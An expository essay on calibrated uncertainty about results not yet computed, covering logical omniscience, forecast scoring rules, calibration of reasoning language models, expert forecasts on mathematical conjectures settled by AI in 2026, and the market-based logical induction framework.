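# Calibrated uncertainty about unfinished computation, and when an AI should think longer

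## Uncertainty about results that could be computed

Computational uncertainty is uncertainty about a result that the available information already determines and that more computation alone would reveal. Examples are uncertainty about the sum of two long numbers that one has written down but not yet added, and about the output of a program that one has never run despite having its full source code. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts it with the more familiar uncertainty about unobserved facts, using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer who knows exactly which algorithm the computer implements may still be uncertain about its output. The input might depend on a coin toss that the observer did not see, or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, which the observer has never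 worked out.

Uncertainty about the coin is empirical, because thinking can't reveal how it landed and somebody has to look. The digit's parity follows from the definition of pi, so finding it takes computation rather than observation, and an ordinary laptop can do it in moments. Uncertainty about the truth of a mathematical statement, such as whether the digit is even, is usually called logical uncertainty. Most practical problems involve both kinds. A weather service lacks perfect measurements of today's atmosphere, and it also lacks the computing time to run its simulation on as fine a grid as it would like.

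Papers on machine learning often divide uncertainty differently, into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the question. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge, which more training data or better retrieval could reduce, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. The digit of pi doesn't fit neatly into either category, since the question is clear and the model doesn't need to look anything up. Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015), in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, count such cases as epistemic because information is missing. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it obscures the fact that more arithmetic would resolve the uncertainty.

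### Logical omniscience

In the standard Bayesian account of uncertainty, a reasoner's degrees of belief are probabilities, and new evidence changes them by Bayes' theorem. This works well for the coin but fails for the digit, because if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, since B holds in every case where A does. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, in the logician's sense that no possible case makes the first statement true and the second false. So a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2. The same goes for every theorem, however long its shortest proof. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

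Philosophers use the term logical omniscience for the requirement that a reasoner be certain of every logical truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* derives this requirement from the probability axioms. A reasoner's probabilities over all the possibilities add up to 1, and a logical truth holds in every possibility, so it has probability 1. *Embedded Agency* (2019) states the consequence: "A Bayesian knows the consequences of all of its beliefs."

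One of the good arguments for keeping the rule concerns bets. Someone who gives a claim probability 0.75 and its negation 0.30 will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so this person loses $5 whatever happens. A similar argument applies to mathematics. Someone who gives a true statement about pi a probability of 10% should be glad to sell, for $20, a ticket worth $100 if the statement is true, and would be certain to lose $80.

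But the seller cannot see the guarantee without doing the calculation. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a first-year logic student checking the formula ((p → q) → p) → p with a four-row truth table. It hardly seems irrational for the student to start out unsure and grow more confident as each row comes out true, yet the axioms require certainty before the first row. Some philosophers accept this requirement and treat omniscience as an ideal. Pettigrew instead weakens the theory to permit the student's doubt. Logical induction, proposed by Garrabrant and colleagues, also lets probabilities improve as proofs become available.

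In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entails a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. This calculation rightly made him more confident in his theory. But as with the truth table, he had made no new observation, and on the usual reading of the Bayesian rule, a reasoner without new evidence should not change any probability.

The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute that digit to comply fully with the theory, even when the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for "the cost of thinking" or whether that would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the difficulty is entirely general, not specific to pi.

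### Where the problem arises

Mathematicians face this uncertainty whenever they have evidence for a statement but no proof. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. When Yitang Zhang proved a weaker bound on the gaps between primes in 2013, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence in the conjecture. They could not say by how much, because Bayes' theorem does not cover statements that a perfect Bayesian would already know to be true or false.

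Uncertainty about results that could be computed arises many times a second in numerical software. Hennig and colleagues take the function exp(−sin²(3x) − x²), which a computer can evaluate at any point in nanoseconds, and ask for the area under its curve between −3 and 3. The area is a definite number, but no simple formula gives it, so a program has to estimate it from finitely many points. The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the area beneath them. With seven evenly spaced points it gives 1.76, with thirteen it gives 1.21, and with twenty-five it gives 1.14, which is correct to two decimals. A program that stops at thirteen points has an answer with an unknown error, even though it has the complete formula for the function. Probabilistic numerics develops methods that return a probability distribution over the true value instead of a single estimate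 such as 1.21.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a newer case. They generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate work, called a reasoning chain, before it gives a final answer. Developers can train it by rewarding correct results or supplying worked examples, for instance. Test-time compute is the computation the trained model uses on a particular question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, distinguish several ways to use test-time compute. The model can extend a single chain. It can also finish many separate attempts, from which a vote or a scoring program picks the answer, or search among unfinished chains, extending the promising ones and dropping the rest.

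OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, an early model of this type, and showed how much extra computation could improve results. On a 2024 American mathematics exam for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised that to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had solved 12%. Reasoning systems have since become mainstream, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. However, Hariri and colleagues point out that more attempts can lower accuracy when an imperfect scoring function chooses among them, because a larger pool also contains more wrong answers that happen to score well.

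Halfway through a chain, the model is in much the same position as the logic student after two rows of the table. The question already fixes the correct answer. The model could even answer at once: Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, made a model that forecasts world events give its answer before it had reasoned at all. What remains uncertain is whether an answer given now would be right, and whether another thousand tokens would make it better. (The model picks each token partly at random, so its own final answer can vary from run to run. The correct one does not.)

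A reasoner has to decide what probability to assign to a result that nobody has finished computing, and whether to compute more before acting. The second decision depends on the first, because further computation is worth the time only if it has a fair chance of improving the answer, and the reasoner has to estimate that chance before doing the computation.

### How to score a probability

A probability forecast such as 70% cannot be checked against a single outcome, so calibration has to be measured over many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if, among the forecasts given with probability p, about a share p come true. Overconfidence is the amount by which the average stated probability of success exceeds the actual success rate.

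The most common summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the forecasts into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to the number of forecasts it holds:

ECE = Σ (forecasts in bin ÷ all forecasts) × |success rate in bin − average confidence in bin|

ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a worse defect, which is that a forecaster can push ECE towards zero by giving the overall success rate for all questions, without distinguishing between them.

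The Brier score is harder to cheat. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and lower is better. Take ten questions, of which a model answers seven correctly, and compare a forecast of 0.7 on every question with a forecast of 0.9 on every question:

0.7 each time: 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21
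0.9 each time: 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

The honest 0.7 scores better, and it would beat any other constant too. If the true chance of success is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. A scoring rule is called proper if stating the true chance gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if, as here, no other forecast does as well. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recounts Brier's remark that his score could not be "gamed".

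In the formula, the score has two parts. The first, (p − q)², penalizes poor calibration. The second, called refinement, measures how mixed the outcomes are among questions that received the same forecast. *Calibeating* (2022) describes refinement as the lowest Brier score that anyone could reach by keeping the forecaster's groups of questions and correcting the number attached to each group.

Refinement is closely related to discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate the cases that succeed from the cases that fail, whatever their average level. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet. Draw one correct answer and one incorrect answer at random, and bet that the correct one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, counting a tie as half a win, so 0.5 is chance and 1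 is perfect. Adding two more forecasters to the ten questions shows how the measures come apart:

| Forecasts on the ten questions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 on five (all correct), 0.4 on five (two correct) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| The same two groups, with 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.86 |

The constant forecast of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. The forecaster in the last row has the worst Brier score of the four, but doubling each of its forecasts would give it the best.

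Researchers disagree about which measure to prioritize. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because models' self-reported confidence is often on the wrong scale. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores whether the confidence values themselves are meaningful. *CALIBER* (2026) reports it together with ECE and the Brier score. The best choice seems to depend on the use. Ranking answers is enough to pick out the five least certain for a second look. But a system that weighs its chance of error against another minute of computing needs an accurate probability, and it can correct a bad scale only if it has a record of past outcomes.

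For language models, "confidence" can mean several things. It may be the probability of the answer's text under the model's output distribution, a figure the model writes when asked how sure it is, or the amount of hedging in its prose. A model may be well calibrated on one of these measures and poorly calibrated on another, so evaluators should state which one they measured. Developers of the major models mostly don't report calibration for any of them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

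## What calibration means when the answer is already fixed

A forecast that a particular number is "30% likely" to be prime can describe a group of statements, about 30% of which are true, even though the answer was fixed before anyone asked. This works as well for arithmetic as for tomorrow's rain. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, a good reasoner who knows nothing that bears on a statement should give it a probability that matches the rate at which similar claims are true. For example, the claim that a remote digit of pi is a 7 should get about 10%. They add that this requirement is difficult to state formally, and much of the difficulty is in defining "similar".

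### A number near one trillion

A forecaster who knows only the rough size of 1,000,000,000,039 should start with a probability of about 3.6% that it is prime. The share of primes among whole numbers near N is about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and near one trillion that is 1/27.6, or 3.6%.

The last digit shows that the number is odd. Half of all numbers are odd, and so are all primes of this size, so the share of primes among odd numbers is twice as high, 7.2%. The digits add up to 13, which isn't a multiple of 3, so the number isn't divisible by 3. This test removes a third of the odd numbers and none of the primes, which raises the forecast by half, to 10.9%. Ruling out 5 raises it by a quarter, to 13.6%. Dividing by all 25 primes below 100 without finding a factor raises it to 30%. A composite number of this size must have a prime factor below one million, so after 78,498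 divisions without finding a factor, the forecaster can be certain that the number is prime.

The table shows what happens when a forecaster applies the same tests to every number of about this size and forecasts 0 for any number that fails.

| Prime factors tested | Numbers that pass | Forecast for those that pass | Brier score over all numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.6% | 0.0349 |
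| 2 | 50% | 7.2% | 0.0336 |
| 2 and 3 | 33% | 10.9% | 0.0323 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 27% | 13.6% | 0.0313 |
| All below 100 | 12% | 30% | 0.0253 |
| All below one million | 3.6% | 100% | 0 |

The forecast in every row is perfectly calibrated. "30% likely" here means that about 30% of the numbers of this size without a prime factor below 100 are prime. The lower forecasts weren't mistakes, even though the number was prime. Two calibrated forecasters can also give different probabilities for the same number, so calibration doesn't single out one right probability. For example, a forecaster who has tested only whether 3 divides it says 5.4%, and one who has tested only whether 2 divides it says 7.2%. The Brier score still favours the forecaster who has done more work, because computation makes forecasts sharper (closer to 0 or 1).

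The figures also assume that the number was drawn at random from all numbers of its size, but the numbers people ask about are seldom chosen that way. 1,000,000,000,039 is the smallest prime above one trillion, and numbers like it often appear in print for that reason. A forecaster that takes its numbers from books about primes but still starts from a 3.6% chance that each is prime will be badly calibrated.

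The test for 3 also shows how a forecast should relate to its own next value. Before adding up the digits, the forecaster stands at 7.24%. Two thirds of odd numbers pass the test and move to 10.86%, while one third fail and drop to 0:

⅔ × 10.86% + ⅓ × 0% = 7.24%

The average of the possible next forecasts equals the present one. A sequence of forecasts with this property at every step is a martingale.

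### Statements that stand or fall together

Counting outcomes works for primes because whether one number is prime has little bearing on whether most others are. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which statements come in correlated clusters. Suppose the first cluster holds ten statements, and each later cluster is ten times as large as the one before. Each cluster is assigned its own remote digit of pi, and all its statements are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner that can't compute these digits in time can do no better than give every statement a probability of 50%.

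At the end of any cluster, that cluster makes up at least 90% of all the statements so far. The share of true statements is therefore either at least 90% or at most 10%. After ten clusters, the reasoner has forecast 50% about 11 billion times, and its expected calibration error is at least 0.4.

Those 11 billion statements contain only ten independent outcomes, far too few to judge calibration. The example also works only if the answers arrive late. A reasoner that knew about the clusters, and learned whether each statement was true before forecasting the next, would assign 0 or 100% to the rest of a cluster after seeing its first answer. Because of examples like this one, the general guarantee for logical inductors is only that their average error repeatedly returns close to zero, and it may not stay there.

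Real mathematics has clusters too, especially complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. One example is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the theorist Bill Gasarch counts 15 to 20 problems tied to it so closely that either all of them have an algorithm substantially faster than n² steps or none does. Somebody who gives the same answer for twenty such problems, with 95% confidence in each, has effectively made one bet, because the answers will be all right or all wrong.

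### Famous conjectures

It is hard to find a group of statements similar to a famous conjecture. But AI systems settled dozens of famous open problems in 2026, so we can compare what experts believed about those problems with what turned out to be true.

Mathematicians have been wrong at least twice about the fastest way to multiply. Murtagh (2026), in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, recounts that they thought for millennia that the method taught in schools was the fastest, until a 23-year-old student beat it in 1960. By 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven had reduced the time to multiply two n-bit numbers to about n log n steps, and most experts believed that nobody could do better. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that does very slightly better. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*,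 remarks that most results in that release were "at least supposed to be true", but that this one was not supposed to be.

The same release contained 372 results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, highlights those that interest him as a complexity theorist. One is a positive answer to a question about quantum computers that he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. Most specialists had expected a negative answer. Another is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard even to approximate and which many of his colleagues had doubted. A third result, that randomness adds no power to computations with very little memory, surprised nobody.

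The exponential-time hypothesis holds that 3-SAT, a standard puzzle about satisfying logical formulas, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The theorist Lance Fortnow, Gasarch's co-blogger, discussed a stronger version in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). He was not completely confident that it was true, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon. In October 2026 a single OpenAI algorithm refuted both versions, as he reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

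Another example is the exponent of matrix multiplication, the number ω such that multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^ω steps. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues' "extreme confidence" that ω = 2, though he saw no strong argument for it. OpenAI proved in November that ω is exactly 9/4. People had therefore overestimated what algorithms could do with matrices, whereas they had underestimated it for integer multiplication and 3-SAT.

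Other beliefs turned out to be correct. Bernhard Riemann wrote in 1859 that his hypothesis about the zeta function was very probably true, and Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports the proof that Levent Alpöge obtained with Anthropic's models. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) reports that his own conjecture with Andris Ambainis, which limits the speedups available to quantum computers, was also true, as the two had predicted.

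The experts were right about half the time on these examples. But people chose to write about these results, and surprising results get more attention. Harvey's remark suggests the experts did much better over the whole October release. This is the reference-class problem. A single case belongs to many groups with different success rates, and the case itself doesn't determine which group to use.

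Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are not easy to solve. Emanuele Viola cited past surprises as a reason to doubt this view. Fortnow replied in Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018) that Viola was cherry-picking, and compared him to somebody who expects to win the lottery because other people have won. He wrote that most theorems had gone the way experts expected and that the field had seen no surprise of that size since the early 1990s. The claim about recent surprises is now out of date. His point about most theorems still stands, although they may be too broad a class to be much of a guide to the hardest conjectures.

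A narrower class might consist of beliefs that rest on failed attempts to find a faster algorithm. Gasarch lists such failures as evidence for both P ≠ NP and the hardness of 3SUM, and says each time that this isn't mathematical evidence. Similar failures had also supported the school method, the n log n bound and the exponential-time hypothesis. But Gasarch has a further reason to believe P ≠ NP, which he finds more compelling: a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. Even this narrower class may therefore be a poor fit for P ≠ NP.

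Another possible class is bounds that look too neat to be accidental. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Gasarch, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of a travelling-salesman problem for which a 1976 algorithm guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times the shortest length. Some people thought 1.5 was optimal, partly because it is a "pretty number", but in 2020 three researchers improved it by 10⁻³⁶. However, 9/4 is also a pretty number, and it is the true value of ω.

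Even with an agreed class, one outcome is weak evidence of calibration. In 2018 the theorist Ryan Williams gave P ≠ NP a probability of 80%, and Fortnow thought the remaining 20% was nearly 20 points too high. If Fortnow's figure is taken to be 99%, a proof of P ≠ NP would favour him over Williams by a ratio of only 99 to 80. Ten independent conjectures that all went as expected would be better evidence, though a forecaster whose true hit rate is 80% would still get all ten right about 11% of the time. In a passage reproduced on Stack Exchange, Williams called his numbers "nothing too rigorous" and put more weight on how they compare across problems, which amounts to a claim of discrimination rather than calibration.

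Aaronson and Fortnow now agree that P ≠ NP but disagree about when a proof will come. On November 25, 2026, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far". AI had just proved that ω is greater than 2, a result he had never expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. It had also proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which theorists have regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

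Eight days later, Fortnow repeated his long-standing forecast in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he won't see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, and he sees no good approach. A reader objected that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months, so Fortnow would need to be confident that humans could not settle the question in centuries. The reader compared the problem to Kepler's conjecture about packing spheres, which might once have looked hopeless because a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement.

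The timing of a proof depends partly on what people and companies do, so this disagreement mixes empirical with computational uncertainty. Forecasting the timing still requires a reference class, and an obvious candidate is problems that experts expected never to see solved. Gasarch describes some in Computational Complexity's *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026), but he chose them because OpenAI had just solved them, so they can't show how often such problems get solved. Estimating that rate would require a list made in advance, including the problems that are still open. *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019) describes data on the odds of problems other than P versus NP as scant.

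Individual forecasters have short track records. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch scores his own predictions of when the Unique Games Conjecture would be proved. In 2006 he wrongly expected a proof by 2011, and in 2016 he correctly expected one by 2026. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, but it took months. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls writing in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, but less than five years later it was finding the proofs.

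Both men most recently erred by expecting results too late, which is some reason to expect a proof sooner than Fortnow does. But the 2026 results that arrived sooner than expected have a common cause, the rapid improvement of a few AI systems, so they should count as closer to one surprise than to dozens. Aaronson's forecast can't be scored, because "not far" gives no date.

### Revisions that a forecaster could have foreseen

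A forecaster can use the martingale condition to check its probabilities before the answer is known. Suppose it knows that its probabilities for a certain kind of question rise by ten points, on average, after an hour of work. If the later probabilities are better informed, the current ones are too low, and the forecaster should raise them now. Otherwise a trader could buy tickets at the forecaster's current prices and, on average, sell them back at a profit an hour later.

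Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, prove the condition for reasoning chains. An exact forecast of whether a chain will end in the correct answer must be a martingale, provided that the way the model continues stays fixed. Such a forecast already averages over everything the remaining reasoning might do, so its next revision can't be predictable. (This has consequences for deciding when to stop a chain.)

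A bad forecaster can also meet the condition. For example, one that always gives 50% meets it, as does one that starts at 50% and then tosses a coin to choose between 10% and 90%.

*Martingale Score* (He et al., 2025) turns the condition into a test of language models. The test compares the belief a model expresses in its most immediate output with the belief it ends with after extended reasoning or after engaging with outside evidence. A straight line is fitted over many questions to predict the change in belief from the initial belief. The score is the slope of that line, and it should be zero. A positive slope means that beliefs that start high tend to rise and beliefs that start low tend to fall, a pattern the paper calls belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts ten points higher than another gains, on average, one point more.

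They found widespread entrenchment across models and prompting methods, in forecasts of world events, answers to value-laden questions and reviews of academic papers. Where they could check answers, worse scores went with lower accuracy. Computation alone couldn't answer most of these questions, so the results are only indirect evidence about how models handle a half-finished calculation.

The score also misses some violations of the martingale condition. A model whose confidence rises by five points on every question violates the condition, but the slope is zero because the rise is the same at every initial confidence. Random noise in the initial reading can also hide entrenchment, because it has the opposite effect on the slope. Unusually high first readings tend to be followed by lower ones, which pushes the slope below zero.

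A positive slope also doesn't show which of the two beliefs is miscalibrated. Suppose a model starts at 40% on half of its questions and 60% on the rest, and moves to 20% and 80% after reasoning. The slope is 2. If the true success rates are 20% and 80%, the model was underconfident at first and the reasoning corrected this. If they are 40% and 60%, the reasoning made it overconfident. We can only tell which happened by checking outcomes. Zhou and colleagues restart the model several times from the same point in a chain of reasoning and count how often it reaches the correct answer, so they don't have to rely on its stated beliefs.

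A serious objection to the condition is that a reasoner with limited computing power can't work out its own expected revision. It would have to consider what it would conclude from each possible result of the next computation, which may take as much computing as just running it. And when the answer is fixed, only one result is really possible. Testing 1,000,000,000,039 for divisibility by 3 was always going to come out the same way, and anyone who had already added up the digits could have foreseen the rise from 7.2% to 10.9%.

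That doesn't make 7.2% a bad forecast for somebody who hadn't added them up. A faster computer can often predict a slower one's revisions. A revision is a fault when the forecaster could have predicted it with the computation it had to spare. Saying 3.6% when the last digit is visible is such a fault, since checking that digit doubles the figure. So is a steady upward drift in a record of past forecasts. If a model's confidence has risen by an average of five points between its first and later forecasts on thousands of unrelated questions, and the later forecasts have proved accurate, its developers can add five points to the first forecast without predicting any single revision.

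So the condition holds in a weaker form, which rules out only patterns of revision that can be found with limited computation. Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar restriction. They judge a reasoner's probabilities by whether a trader could exploit them, and count only trading strategies that an algorithm can generate in polynomial time. In the limit, a reasoner that passes this test expects no net change in its own forecasts.

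## Assigning probabilities to unproved statements

The idea of counting only bets that an efficient algorithm could find developed from earlier attempts to relax the rules of probability for reasoners with limited time.

### Relaxing the axioms

In 1950 I. J. Good proposed replacing full logical consistency with a weaker condition that a reasoner with limited time to think could meet. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman worked out what full consistency means for probabilities over mathematical statements, which describes the beliefs a reasoner should reach after thinking forever. That reasoner gives every theorem probability 1 and every refutable statement probability 0. If A and B can't both be true, it gives "A or B" the sum of their probabilities. These are the ordinary probability axioms, but they apply only to those final beliefs.

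In a 1967 paper, Leonard Savage listed several things that a theory of limited reasoners should provide, including a probability of about 10% that a remote digit of pi is a 7. In a paper the same year, Ian Hacking called for a weaker betting argument and relaxed the rule that B must be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B, so that it applies only once the reasoner has proved the implication. Ellery Eells found flaws in Hacking's solution in 1990 but agreed that the betting argument needed weakening. He pointed out that a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can guarantee a profit, so the standard argument implies that everyone who isn't logically omniscient is irrational.

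These proposals left open what probability to assign to a statement before it is proved. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that nobody has yet run on the input 7. A reasoner could be 100% sure that the output will be 0 and also 100% sure that it will be 1, correct itself only when the run finishes, and still satisfy Gaifman's conditions in the end. A good reasoner would notice much earlier that the two claims can't both be true.

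Some of the goals also conflict. Gaifman wanted a reasoner to approach certainty about a universal claim as it sees more and more examples of it. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable procedure can converge on beliefs that meet this requirement, satisfy a very weak consistency condition and avoid certainty about statements that have no proof. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up Gaifman's requirement.

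### Beliefs as market prices

In logical induction, every statement in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner publishes a price for every share and must buy and sell at that price. The reasoner's probability for a statement φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the price of φ's share that day.

A slow, reliable process adds theorems to a list. By day n, for example, the list might contain everything that Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) can prove in at most n characters. The reasoner can read the list, but it must assign probabilities to statements long before they appear there.

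A trader is a program that reads the history of prices and places orders. Only efficient traders count, meaning those whose running time is at most polynomial in n. Their orders must also change continuously with the price. Without this second condition, traders could buy a statement such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any price from 50 cents up, and no price would balance their orders.

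Most shares concern undecided statements, so a trader's wealth on a given day is uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues value the trader's holdings in every way that the published theorems still allow. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the theorem "A or B" is published, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining valuation, even if nobody ever settles either statement.

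A trader exploits the market if these valuations, across all days, never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the statement is proved on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

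Garrabrant and colleagues prove that computable logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm works through a list of all efficient traders, gives each a budget and merges them into one trader, with less weight on those further down the list. On day n it searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, however the undecided statements turn out. Such prices exist because the traders' orders vary continuously with prices. The merged trader's total gains are therefore at most $1, so it can't exploit the market. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the merged trader could too, so no efficient trader can.

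### Why prices must settle

The proof that prices converge shows how the criterion works. If the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

The amount it trades has to vary continuously with the price, so it starts buying when the price falls below 45 cents, buys more as the price drops, and owns one full share by 40 cents. It starts selling above 55 cents and has sold everything by 60. It never holds more than one share. Without that limit, it might buy 10 shares in the first dip, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third. It would make money each time it bought and resold, but its possible losses would be unbounded.

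Let Tᵢ be the amount it buys on day i (negative when it sells) and pᵢ the price in dollars. Its cash is minus the sum of Tᵢpᵢ, which we can rewrite by measuring each price from 50 cents:

cash = Σ Tᵢ(0.50 − pᵢ) − 0.50 × (shares held)

Every purchase is at least 5 cents below 50 and every sale is at least 5 cents above, so each term in the sum is at least 0.05 × |Tᵢ|. The trader holds at most one share, and therefore

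cash ≥ 0.05 × Σ |Tᵢ| − 0.50

So the trader is never more than 50 cents down, and any share it holds is worth at least zero. Its total volume of trade, Σ |Tᵢ|, grows without limit because the trader keeps buying a share and selling it again, so its wealth does too. No efficient trader can make unlimited gains against a logical inductor while its losses stay limited, so the price of φ must converge. The same argument works for any other pair of prices.

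Similar traders enforce Gaifman's conditions. For instance, if the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof to appear and then buy a share every day. Statements that the axioms can neither prove nor refute end up with prices strictly between 0 and 1.

### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

Convergence alone is not impressive, because a program could converge on every theorem by giving each statement probability 0 until its proof turned up and then switching to 1. The more useful results concern sequences of statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that an efficient algorithm can write down even if it can't settle them. These results describe the probability assigned to the nth statement on day n.

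The first result is called provability induction. If every statement in the sequence is a theorem, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1

This holds however long the proofs are. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists, and its running time grows with its input. Let φₙ be the claim that its output on input n is 0, 1 or 2. A logical inductor eventually gives each new φₙ a price near $1 by day n, perhaps long before the run could finish. If it kept underpricing these claims, a trader could buy one, wait for the run to finish, collect the dollar and buy another. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

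The inductor also learns how statements constrain each other. Its prices for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" eventually add up to about $1, even while it cannot tell which is true. This corrects the fault of the reasoner that was certain of two incompatible outputs, but only after the inductor has had time to learn the pattern.

Some sequences have no pattern beyond a frequency. Let φₙ be the claim that a certain digit of pi is a 7, and let the position of the digit grow so fast with n that nobody could compute it by day n. Suppose also that no efficient rule, even one that consults the market's prices, can pick out an infinite subset of these claims that is true more or less often than 10% of the time. Then

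Pₙ(φₙ) → 0.1

This is the answer Savage asked for. The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that these digits of pi are unpredictable in this sense.

The calibration theorems also have conditions. Suppose the price of φₙ lies between 75 and 85 cents on infinitely many days. If the share of true statements among the φₙ from those days converges, its limit is between 75% and 85%. The share may not converge, for example when statements come in large clusters whose members are all true or all false. The theorem then guarantees only that the share keeps returning to that range or arbitrarily close to it.

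A stronger guarantee holds when the reasoner gets good feedback, meaning that an efficient computation can settle each statement on which it is checked before the next one comes up. Let wᵢ be a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much forecast i counts, and let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. Then the average error tends to zero:

Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ(φᵢ) − tᵢ) ÷ Σ wᵢ → 0

The weights can follow any efficient rule, as long as they add up to infinity. Allowing any such rule matters because a forecaster can fake calibration by saying 80% about things it is sure of, to make up for other 80% forecasts that were too high. Weights that pick out the sure things would expose this.

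The last group of results is about the reasoner's own future beliefs. A logical inductor's current price comes to match its expectation of its later price, which is a version of the martingale condition. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain why a reasoner can meet this condition without trusting its future beliefs. For example, a reasoner might give φ a probability of 50% and expect to work out the answer tomorrow, but then to move to 0 if φ is true and to 1 if φ is false. Its expected probability for tomorrow is still 50%, even though it has no confidence in what it will believe then.

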